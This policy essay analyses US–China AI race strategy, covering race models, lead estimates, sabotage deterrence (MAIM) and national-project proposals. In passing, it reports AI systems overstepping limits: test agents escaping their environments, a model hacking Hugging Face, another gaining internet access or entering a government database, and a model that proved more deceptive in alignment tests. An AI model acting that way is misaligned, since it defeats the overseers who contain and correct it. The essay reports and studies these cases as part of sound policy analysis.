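Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, five days after the White House accord with AI companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members.

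Trump told the Super Intelligence Force to keep America ahead in AI, protect the interests of all Americans, and consult groups including companies, consumers and religious organisations. It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has no budget or statutory powers, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

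The Super Intelligence Force first met formally on 15 October and adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Its members commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), they discussed no new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system through which companies warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems. The first case the force took up involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

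The force has therefore done more to address loss of control than the June order did. Its risk report is to cover model control, and its first case concerned an AI system that had acted outside its test. A reporting system would help even without new powers, if companies use it. The force's leaders warned companies that delayed notification "will not be tolerated" but did not say what the penalty would be.

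The report has not been written yet, but the choice of advisers already weakens it. The president's science council includes Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. Huang has called the dangers overblown. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards.

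Ferguson's legal powers come from the FTC, which is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments. The commission can demand documents that companies would rather keep private. But METR is an evaluator, and other evaluators may become more reluctant to examine incidents if doing so could put them under investigation too.

If Aschenbrenner's forecast was right, the force may come to look like the uranium committee of 1939, a slow and underfunded start to something much larger. But so far, Washington has responded to an AI system that hacked on its own mainly by asking companies to police themselves. Basu reported that the White House accord leaves room for future laws and that Amodei called it only "a start".

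### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for starting a full US national project are also reasons to expect disaster. They begin with two assumptions that people like Aschenbrenner make: superintelligence would give whoever has it a decisive military advantage, and states act rationally to survive.

If both are true, China could not safely wait while the United States finished. It would have good reason to sabotage the project or even go to war to stop it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

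The assumed advantage also makes losing control of the system much worse, because an AI powerful enough to defeat China's armed forces could probably defeat the Americans who built it. Anyone who did control it would have power that no court or legislature could resist, so a project meant to defend democracy might end it. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, a short version of the argument, says that Amodei's hope of an "eternal 1991", with America and its allies permanently on top, is a mirage.

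Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, whereas people who favour racing usually treat it as a prisoner's dilemma. To illustrate the difference, suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race or hold back, and each government values the outcomes as follows.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
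| It races and the other holds back | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back and the other races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is always the better choice. It gives a government 5 instead of 4 if the other side holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if it doesn't. In the trust dilemma, holding back is better if the other side does too, because it gives 4 instead of 3. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

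Loss of control can turn the first game into the second. If victory is worth 5 and mutual restraint is worth 4, a 40% chance that the winner loses control of its AI and gets nothing reduces the value of racing alone to 3. The two options are equal when that chance is 20%, and Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% chance of disaster spans that threshold. The payoffs are invented, but the example shows why two people who both accept catastrophic risk can disagree about racing.

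Aschenbrenner could answer that a secure project with a long lead could reduce the chance of losing control. He could add that a trust dilemma still leads to a race if neither government trusts the other. Katzke and Futerman think cooperation is achievable, but it would require better ways to check a rival's training runs than anyone has now. Their argument is stronger as a case against racing than as evidence that a treaty would work.

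### One project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research nonprofit in Oxford, assumed that somebody in the West would build AGI and considered whether a government should merge the projects working on it.

They thought a merger's effect on racing was unclear. It would end the competition between American companies, but it might also alarm China into speeding up. The effect on security was also uncertain, because the intelligence agencies could protect a single project closely but could also help several companies at once.

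Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that merging AI projects into one would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. When several companies have similar models, none of them can dictate terms, customers can go elsewhere, and a company can refuse a government's request. Other parts of society can buy AI nearly as good as the state's. In a merged project, one chain of command would control the strongest AI and nobody outside would have anything comparable.

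Aschenbrenner considered this danger but thought private companies were the greater threat, since a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government. He noted that the US military could already seize power and has not, because of the constitution, the courts and generals who would refuse illegal orders. He trusts these centuries-old checks more than the governance structures of AI companies, which he said collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

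Generals can refuse an order only if it has to go through them. Aschenbrenner himself says in a footnote that a chief executive staging a coup would not need employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. The same would be true of a president who needed few people to fly drones, analyse intelligence or run police computers. In 2025 Davidson, Hadshar and their colleague Lukas Finnveden suggested remedies such as building AI systems that refuse to help with a coup and giving several independent institutions access to the most capable systems. A national project could adopt both if the officials running it agreed to limits on their own power.

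### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in early 2026 suggests how officials might react to restraint. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the military was using its Claude models on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that fire without a human decision.

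Pentagon head Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to comply. If it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for companies that a foreign adversary might exploit, or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to force its cooperation. Amodei refused and pointed out that the two threats were contradictory, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth applied the label. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

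Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. In May the Pentagon signed agreements with eight AI companies, not including Anthropic, to put their models on classified networks, as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) notes.

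The Pentagon had a serious argument that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses its tools. Aschenbrenner says much the same about chief executives. Anthropic's restrictions were about surveillance and weapons, so the episode doesn't show that officials would override a warning about an uncontrollable model. But the government tried to damage the company when it could have just bought from someone else. A scientist inside a national project who reported an inconvenient result would have far less protection than Anthropic did.

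The dispute supports both sides of the argument about a single project. Because Anthropic was a separate company, it could publicly refuse and sue the government. But because it had competitors, the Pentagon could replace it quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* includes a prediction that what governments and businesses buy over the next three years will decide which AI firms operate at scale. If so, the government can put pressure on companies without taking them over.

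Emil Michael, the official now building the Super Intelligence Force's reporting system, also led the Pentagon's side of the dispute with Anthropic and publicly called Amodei a liar. A company has to trust whoever receives its reports of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic may well report anyway, but its lawyers will review each report closely first.

### Selling shares to the world

In 2025, Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the danger of uncontrolled AI widely known, proposed a way to spread ownership of AI without a merger or a treaty. Under his Open Global Investment model, one or more companies would develop advanced AI under the laws of their home country and sell shares to investors around the world, including foreign citizens, pension funds and governments. The home government would still regulate safety and security, and more strictly than it does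 now.

Bostrom argues that countries with a stake in the leading AI project have less reason to race against it or attack it. His proposal could also start quickly, because stock exchanges, company law and investment treaties already exist. He doesn't claim that it is ideal, but compares it with realistic alternatives, such as a national project that treats foreigners as potential enemies and gives them much less of a stake.

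Companies that sell shares to the public also have to disclose things that a classified project would keep secret. According to Basu, for example, Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Bostrom's model spreads profit better than it spreads control. If Anthropic reached the $2 trillion valuation mentioned in the same report, a 1% stake would cost $20 billion, more than the governments of many poor countries spend in a year. The model could add cheaper ways to acquire shares, such as gifts, but someone would have to pay for them. Small shareholders cannot order a company to stop a training run, and most would lose money if it did.

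The home government would also make the final decisions. The sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar had already invested in Anthropic when the US government barred foreigners from the company's best models in June 2026, but their shares gave them no say in the decision.

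## Would a lead over China be spent on safety?

Amodei's coalition and Aschenbrenner's national project have different owners and rules, but their supporters expect both to make AI safer by the same plan. The United States would get well ahead of China, use part of its lead to slow down, test its models and fix their faults, and still finish first. The lead is the time China's best models would need to catch up with America's best, usually counted in months.

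The argument rests on four premises:

1. The lead is long enough for a useful delay.
2. The United States can stop China from closing it during the delay.
3. The people in charge spend it on safety instead of profit or military power.
4. The extra time makes AI safer.

The plan fails if any of its four premises is false. Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming the ones above it held, would give the plan about a one in four chance of working.

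### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, mathematically models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

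The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so at a level of 0.7 the AI succeeds 70% of the time and causes a disaster the other 30%. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At enmity 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the strongest wants to be as careful as it can without losing. The runner-up can overtake it by setting its own safety level below the leader's by slightly more than the lead. If the leader's safety is *s*, the lead is Δ and enmity is *e*, overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up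 a reason to overtake it. Once the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader can take every precaution.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the runner-up would cut its own precautions and win, because its expected utility would be 0.4 from overtaking and only 0.3 from holding back. The table gives the chance of disaster for other values.

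| Lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

A longer lead makes the race safer, and so does less enmity between the teams. If two teams' capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is about 67% at enmity 1 and about 42% at enmity 0.5. Adding a third team at enmity 1 raises it to 75%, which supports Aschenbrenner's plan to merge the American laboratories.

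Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge of teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster for two teams falls to a half at enmity 1 and to zero at enmity 0.5. This complicates the case for having companies and governments reveal more about their models. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can hinder the trust teams need to agree to stop racing.

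Armstrong and colleagues mention that their model leaves out vague information, unequal enmities, uncertainty about safety and races that unfold over time. Everything in the model happens in one move, so nobody can steal an AI model, smuggle chips or catch up while the leader is being careful. The model also assumes that precautions work, so it can't be used to judge whether extra time would make AI safer.

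The model's leader is also a single team, while the American lead belongs to several companies. Amodei says they are rarely more than a few months apart. In the model, a company can be only as careful as its most threatening rival allows. Suppose the leading American company is 0.1 ahead of an American competitor, with an enmity of 0.5 between them, and 0.3 ahead of a Chinese one, with an enmity of 1. Competition with the Chinese company would allow a safety level of 0.3, but competition with the American one allows only 0.2. Extending the lead over China would then not raise the safety level until the American companies had a common rule or a common owner.

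### How long the lead is

Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. On 30 November 2026, Amodei said that American companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Outside measurements deserve more weight than a company's own, but they differ widely.

*Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts in July thought Moonshot's newly released Kimi K3 might cut the gap between American and Chinese models to weeks. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by 6% in June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 23 July 2026).

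The American and British testing institutes released their own results the same day, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their tests asked whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 had nearly caught up by another measure, but on this test it scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

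Estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI kept changing in the autumn. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%, the lowest on record. Later that month Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, revised its index, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more questions that developers cannot see in advance.

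By early December the best Chinese model on the revised index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and ranked 12th, according to Qi Ruifeng, a Chinese AI entrepreneur. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. K3.1 Pro had ranked fourth on the old version. Qi thinks that the new tests are fairer because they measure long, difficult work, and that the old ones may have hidden part of the gap. This is plausible, because if every good model scores above 90% on an easy test, the models will look alike however much they differ on harder work.

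These percentages don't convert neatly into months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggested in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, which is within Amodei's range. A lead of six to nine months would still be shorter than the low end of Anthropic's target.

A comparison of computing power is more favourable to the United States. On 6 November the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. The estimate compares two sites, not the two countries' total capacity, but it matters because companies find it easiest to do their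 largest training runs in one place.

### Smuggled chips and copied models

Chinese companies have so much less computing power that they ought to be further behind than they are. The gap is smaller partly because their engineers are very good at getting more out of fewer chips, and partly because of American technology.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China produces itself (its own computing power, talent and data) from what it gets from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, copied models, purchased training exercises, espionage, returning researchers, and the use of American models to do research. They want to know how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, which could be very different from its size today.

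Suppose, for illustration, that the lead is nine months and American companies work at half speed for a year, making six months' worth of normal progress. If Chinese companies carry on at full speed, they make twelve, and the lead shrinks to three months. But if half of China's progress comes from copying American models, and that half slows to half speed too, Chinese companies make only nine months' progress and the lead is still six. The effect of a slowdown on the lead therefore depends on how China has kept up.

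The copying is mostly distillation, which skips much of the trial and error the first company needed to learn what worked. Distillation helps a company follow the leader but is a poor way to take the lead, because it requires a stronger model to copy. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who said Chinese laboratories use distillation to avoid building their own data pipelines, and a state-owned Chinese outlet that called it the "back door" they depend on.

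tilmanr and Schaeffer give distillation priority because it probably matters a great deal and is fairly easy to fix. Companies can close suspicious accounts and share information about them, or keep their best models in-house, where nobody outside can question them. By May a House committee had unanimously approved a bill on the subject. Chip controls help a little as well, since distillation itself takes computing power.

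Smuggled chips already in China keep working whatever American companies do. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At 2025 prices, $3 billion would buy nearly 100,000 H100s, enough in principle to repeat DeepSeek-R1's training in a little over a day. The real number is probably lower, since smugglers charge more, and the chips are unlikely to have gone to a single buyer.

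American developers borrow from China too. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, found that prominent ones now build products on Chinese open models. This is weak evidence about who is ahead at the frontier, but it means that separating the two industries would also hurt American companies.

Qi thinks the lead has begun to grow again because recursive self-improvement lets the company with the best model pull further ahead, and because American companies are making their abilities harder to copy. Anthropic similarly argues that more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms.

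If they are right, the United States could keep its lead most easily by letting AI improve AI as fast as possible. Amodei wants to slow that process because it could go too fast for people to understand and control the results. The lead would therefore be hardest to keep when the United States most needed to use it to slow down for safety.

### Who would choose to slow down

OpenAI interrupted its work several times in 2026. On 18 August, four weeks after disclosing the attack on Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now runs frontier training without a live internet connection and says it can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds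 of an order to halt.

OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who runs safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

OpenAI gave something up by making these decisions, and it had competitors close behind, so a company can pause without a comfortable lead. But the pauses lasted two weeks or less and came after things had gone wrong, and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by November. Pausing to fix a problem is easier to justify to investors than slowing down because the company is ahead.

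Anthropic has come closer to doing that. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to work such as alignment. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not seem to think that caution would ruin the company.

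Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed Amodei's call for guardrails. Karpf notes that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's first essay on pacing, but adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. Amodei wrote in November that a company in front can pull others towards better safety practices, but conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

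The US government has given less reason to expect that it would use a lead for safety. Trump accepts guardrails only if they don't put the country far behind China, and his Super Intelligence Force has not discussed any new laws. A longer lead might make him more willing to accept rules, as supporters of the lead argument hope. But he gave up part of the lead when he let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in exchange for a share of the proceeds.

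The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was far from building one. Despite the enormous American lead, the work went faster than ever. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, is the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience at that point.

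The comparison is imperfect because the Americans were still at war with Japan and did not think their bomb might escape their control. People who feared their own weapon might have behaved differently. Still, the Americans' original reason for hurrying had disappeared, and they had found new ones.

### What the extra time would buy

Amodei wants an extra year or two because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are worth studying. But future models will be even more worth studying, so anyone who keeps waiting for better ones will never slow down.

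The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has tried to estimate how much time particular measures would gain. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though this may be a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the rest of the company's research continues.

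Waiting periods would cause longer delays. If Anthropic kept its 14-day waiting period for new models as AI took over AI development, Lifland expects AI that fully automates AI research to arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all office work about four weeks later. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants required by law, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges.

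A lead of six to nine months could cover a delay of that size, so it looks as if the United States could adopt Amodei's proposals and stay ahead of China. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the country is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks it gives far too little time, because making the risk very small takes many years of slowing down and America's lead is much shorter than that. He would pause research on AI development as soon as possible and try hard to agree on a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would have the United States proceed as slowly as it could without losing.

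Amodei and Lifland largely agree on the facts about the lead but disagree about how hard it is to make very capable AI safe. Tighter controls on chips and copying might stretch the lead far enough if that takes a year, but no realistic lead would be enough if it takes ten.

The lead may also be shorter than it looks. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. If Chinese companies sped up as much, they could need only four and a half months to close a gap that would have taken them nine.

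### Tegmark's race with no winner

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thinks nobody can win the race to build AI smarter than people. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He calls this one a suicide race because nobody knows how to control such a system, so whoever built it first would lose along with everyone else.

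Tegmark challenges companies that claim to know how to control a system smarter than its makers to publish their plan. A company with a real plan would want its competitors to have it, since even a selfish company would rather lose to AI that somebody controls than to AI that nobody does. He also points out that aircraft makers and nuclear plants must give numerical limits on the risk of an accident before they may operate. No AI company can do this for such a system.

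In terms of the 2013 model, Tegmark thinks the leader's safety level would stay close to zero however large its lead. If so, the extra time would help only if the leader used it to stop.

Anthropic's paper offers a partial answer. It objects to the word "race" because there is no finish line, only a continuing contest for advantage. If so, a country could stay ahead while refusing to build anything it could not control. Tegmark's own alternative is similar, since he wants the United States and China each to restrict their companies, out of self-interest, to AI that people can control. His objection is weak against someone who would use a lead this way, but strong against anyone who would use it to reach superintelligence first.

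Other defenders reply that control is difficult but not hopeless, and that permanent dictatorship is more likely than extinction. Tegmark answers that even people who fear dictatorship most have no reason to build a machine that would escape its makers, and that the Chinese government has none either. This is persuasive if losing control is almost certain. But Amodei has estimated a 10 to 25% chance of disaster, and at those odds someone who thought the alternative was Chinese domination might take the risk.

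In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but questions what it would gain from a lead. A slightly better model would not obviously give a country military control, because factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. Bauschard also shares Katzke and Futerman's doubt that the United States could control AI powerful enough to make those other factors irrelevant.

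### Whether chasing a lead makes the race faster

A security dilemma arises when one country arms to feel safer and its rival, feeling less safe, arms in response. Two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945, Stalin set up a crash atomic bomb programme under his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

*Racing to the Precipice* shows how greater enmity could undo the benefit of a lead. In its model, the leader's safety level is the lead divided by the enmity, so safety rises only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than the enmity does. If chip controls and boasts of dominance raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, the leader's safety level falls from 0.4 to about 0.33, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 67%.

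China shows signs of this reaction. After Anthropic revealed its Mythos Preview model, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst compared China to someone sharpening swords while the other side set up a machine gun. AP's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) found in September that both countries were still racing to build stronger models while voicing worries about them.

Supporters of the lead argument can reasonably reply that China's heavy spending on chips predates the controls, and that a country that wants to go faster may not be able to without the chips. Enmity in the model also cannot exceed 1, so if the two governments already distrust each other about as much as they can, a longer lead only helps.

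Like Anthropic, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that a lead provides bargaining power with Beijing and time for safety work. A country far behind has little hope of winning and more reason to accept limits on both sides. The leader can offer a slowdown and still be ahead.

The history of nuclear weapons gives only mixed support to the idea that a lead helps a country secure safety agreements. In 1946, when the United States had the only atomic bombs, the Soviet Union refused its plan for international control. Serious talks on limiting long-range missiles began in 1969, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. A country that is behind may refuse a deal because it would make its inferiority permanent. Washington and Beijing agreed to an incident hotline in September 2026, when some published measures showed the gap between them in AI near its narrowest, although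 a hotline requires little of either side.

A lead gives bargaining power only if the leader is willing to trade some of the lead away. Amodei would keep the export controls, so American negotiators could not offer Beijing chips, which are probably what it wants most. They would have to persuade it mainly with a promise to slow down.

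## What would these plans do about rivals outside them?

An AI system that escaped its makers would not stay in the country where it was built. An OpenAI agent has already got into an Australian government database. If a company in China or elsewhere lost control of a stronger system, Americans would be in danger however careful their own companies had been.

Neither a coalition of democracies nor a national project could give that company orders. People who don't want a global body to do so have suggested threatening to sabotage the company's project or bargaining with its government.

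### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a government would want to sabotage a rival's rush to build superintelligence if it expected either of two outcomes. The rival might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. Or it might keep control and use the system to track every nuclear submarine or shoot down every missile, and other countries would then survive only if the rival let them.

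Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotaging a rival's bid for AI dominance would be fairly easy, because the largest data centres are conspicuous and fragile. Any government planning such a bid must therefore expect its rivals to ruin it, and should decide not to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and compare it to the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear powers from attacking one another. They think it already exists and that governments mainly need to notice it. Nobody has to negotiate a treaty, so gridlock at the UN doesn't matter.

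A rival could escalate its sabotage in stages. Its spies would find out what the project was doing. Hackers, or employees secretly working for the rival, might then spoil the training so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, the rival could openly attack the data centre's cooling system or the power plant that supplies it. It could then fire missiles at the building, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary, and finally threaten a wider conflict. A country could bury its data centres, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long, and hackers could still get in.

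They object to a national project like Aschenbrenner's for the same reason. They don't believe China would watch the United States build superintelligence and accept whatever followed.

Deterrence of this kind could go badly wrong, so under these plans governments would tell one another in advance which projects would provoke which response. Countries would also build data centres far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people, and let rivals see enough of the work inside that nobody attacks a harmless one.

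Sabotage wouldn't deter terrorists, because they have no data centres to lose. For them, and for small pariah states, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend non-proliferation measures like those for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would track advanced AI chips, partly through features that report a chip's location, and stop smugglers. Developers would guard their model weights against theft and build in safeguards against misuse, much as DNA synthesis companies check orders for known pathogens. These measures are weakest for models whose developers publish the weights, because anyone can download them.

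### Seeing the project and knowing where the line is

During the Cold War each superpower could count the other's missile silos from space. Satellites can find a data centre but can't show how good its models are. Soon after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, the forecaster Peter Wildeford argued that this difference undermines the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves listed monitoring rival projects among the "wicked problems", meaning open-ended problems with no clean solution. Hendrycks has since replied that frontier companies are poorly defended against spies, so a rival would probably hear of a major advance.

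That reply holds only while the companies stay easy to spy on. If Aschenbrenner's secure site worked as planned, China could not see what the project was doing and might assume the worst. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend better protection for model weights against terrorists, which would also make it a little harder for rival governments to see what the companies are doing.

MAIM can deter a government without being certain to stop its bid for dominance, but the more the government values dominance, the higher the chance of failure must be. Suppose a government values dominance at 5, mutual restraint at 4 and failure at 0. It should hold back once rivals have more than a 20% chance of stopping its bid. If they have a 70% chance of noticing the project and an 80% chance of stopping a project they notice, the combined chance is 56%, which is enough to deter it. But if the government values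 dominance at 20, the chance of failure must be above 80%, so 56% is far too low.

The line between an ordinary project and a bid for dominance is also unclear, because each new AI model is only somewhat better than the last, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. One possible line is recursive self-improvement with little human involvement, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", but that also develops gradually. They count defining the thresholds among the wicked problems and answer that governments can clarify them by talking to each other. In April 2025 MIRI published *Refining MAIM*, on the changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. MIRI later drafted the strict treaty, which sets a precise cap of 10²⁴ operations on training runs, though someone has to measure the operations used.

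### Would sabotage start a war?

Under MAIM, a country would have to strike another that had attacked nobody, whereas under mutual assured destruction it retaliates after being attacked. The victim might hit back at the saboteur's data centres or at something else. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, and a nervous government could mistake a fault for an attack.

Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to human-level AI might act before the advantage became permanent. They could disrupt the American projects, move against Taiwan, or attack American interests elsewhere. MAIM assumes that a threatened rival would target the AI project, but it could instead target Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced AI chips.

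Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they are describing a danger and do not urge anyone to attack. Covert sabotage is less provocative than bombing, and they want agreed warnings so that a crisis stops early. This is reasonable, but it makes deterrence depend on the rivals understanding each other well.

The history of nuclear sabotage is also discouraging. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did nothing, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq continued in secret until inspectors uncovered the programme ten years later. Around 2009 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, and Iran replaced them. Such attacks usually only delayed a programme. The delay might be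 even shorter for an AI project, whose engineers can restart from a saved copy if they have kept one out of reach.

### What has tested the idea

Data centres have proved as vulnerable as Hendrycks and colleagues said. In March 2026 Amazon said drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, while Iran was firing on Gulf states. These were commercial sites in a regional war, so the strikes show that a state can hit a data centre but give little evidence of whether threatening such strikes would deter anyone.

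A better test of MAIM came when AI companies began an early form of recursive self-improvement, the development Hendrycks and colleagues consider most destabilising. China publicly complained about American hegemony, then agreed to talks. Perhaps Chinese leaders think the dangerous threshold is still distant, or don't believe the companies, or have started sabotage that nobody has discovered. MAIM is hard to test because its early stages are secret.

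The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in the theory, because it came out of a test of hacking ability, which no government would have called a bid for dominance. The threat of sabotage can discourage leaders from choosing a reckless project, but it can't deter an accident they didn't expect. Fear of sabotage might make them more careful about any project that looked threatening from outside, which would help somewhat.

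### Three offers to China

Aschenbrenner would wait until the United States had pulled well ahead, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of safety if it gave up superintelligence. He expects Chinese leaders would accept because they would know they were going to lose.

Aschenbrenner's offer to China depends on a promise that nothing could force the United States to keep once it had a decisive advantage. Congress broke the spirit of the Quebec Agreement with Britain, a close ally, within three years. Chinese leaders who foresaw this would do better to sabotage the project or steal from it while they still could. The offer is therefore strongest if China believes it long before the United States has to honour it.

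Amodei's third step would start talks sooner, while keeping the chip controls and slowing American companies by no more than their lead over Chinese projects. If they slowed further, he argues, Chinese projects might "militarily dominate democracies". In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) objects that Amodei is antagonising the country America most needs to work with, and that he implies, without evidence, that people in China don't care about losing control of AI.

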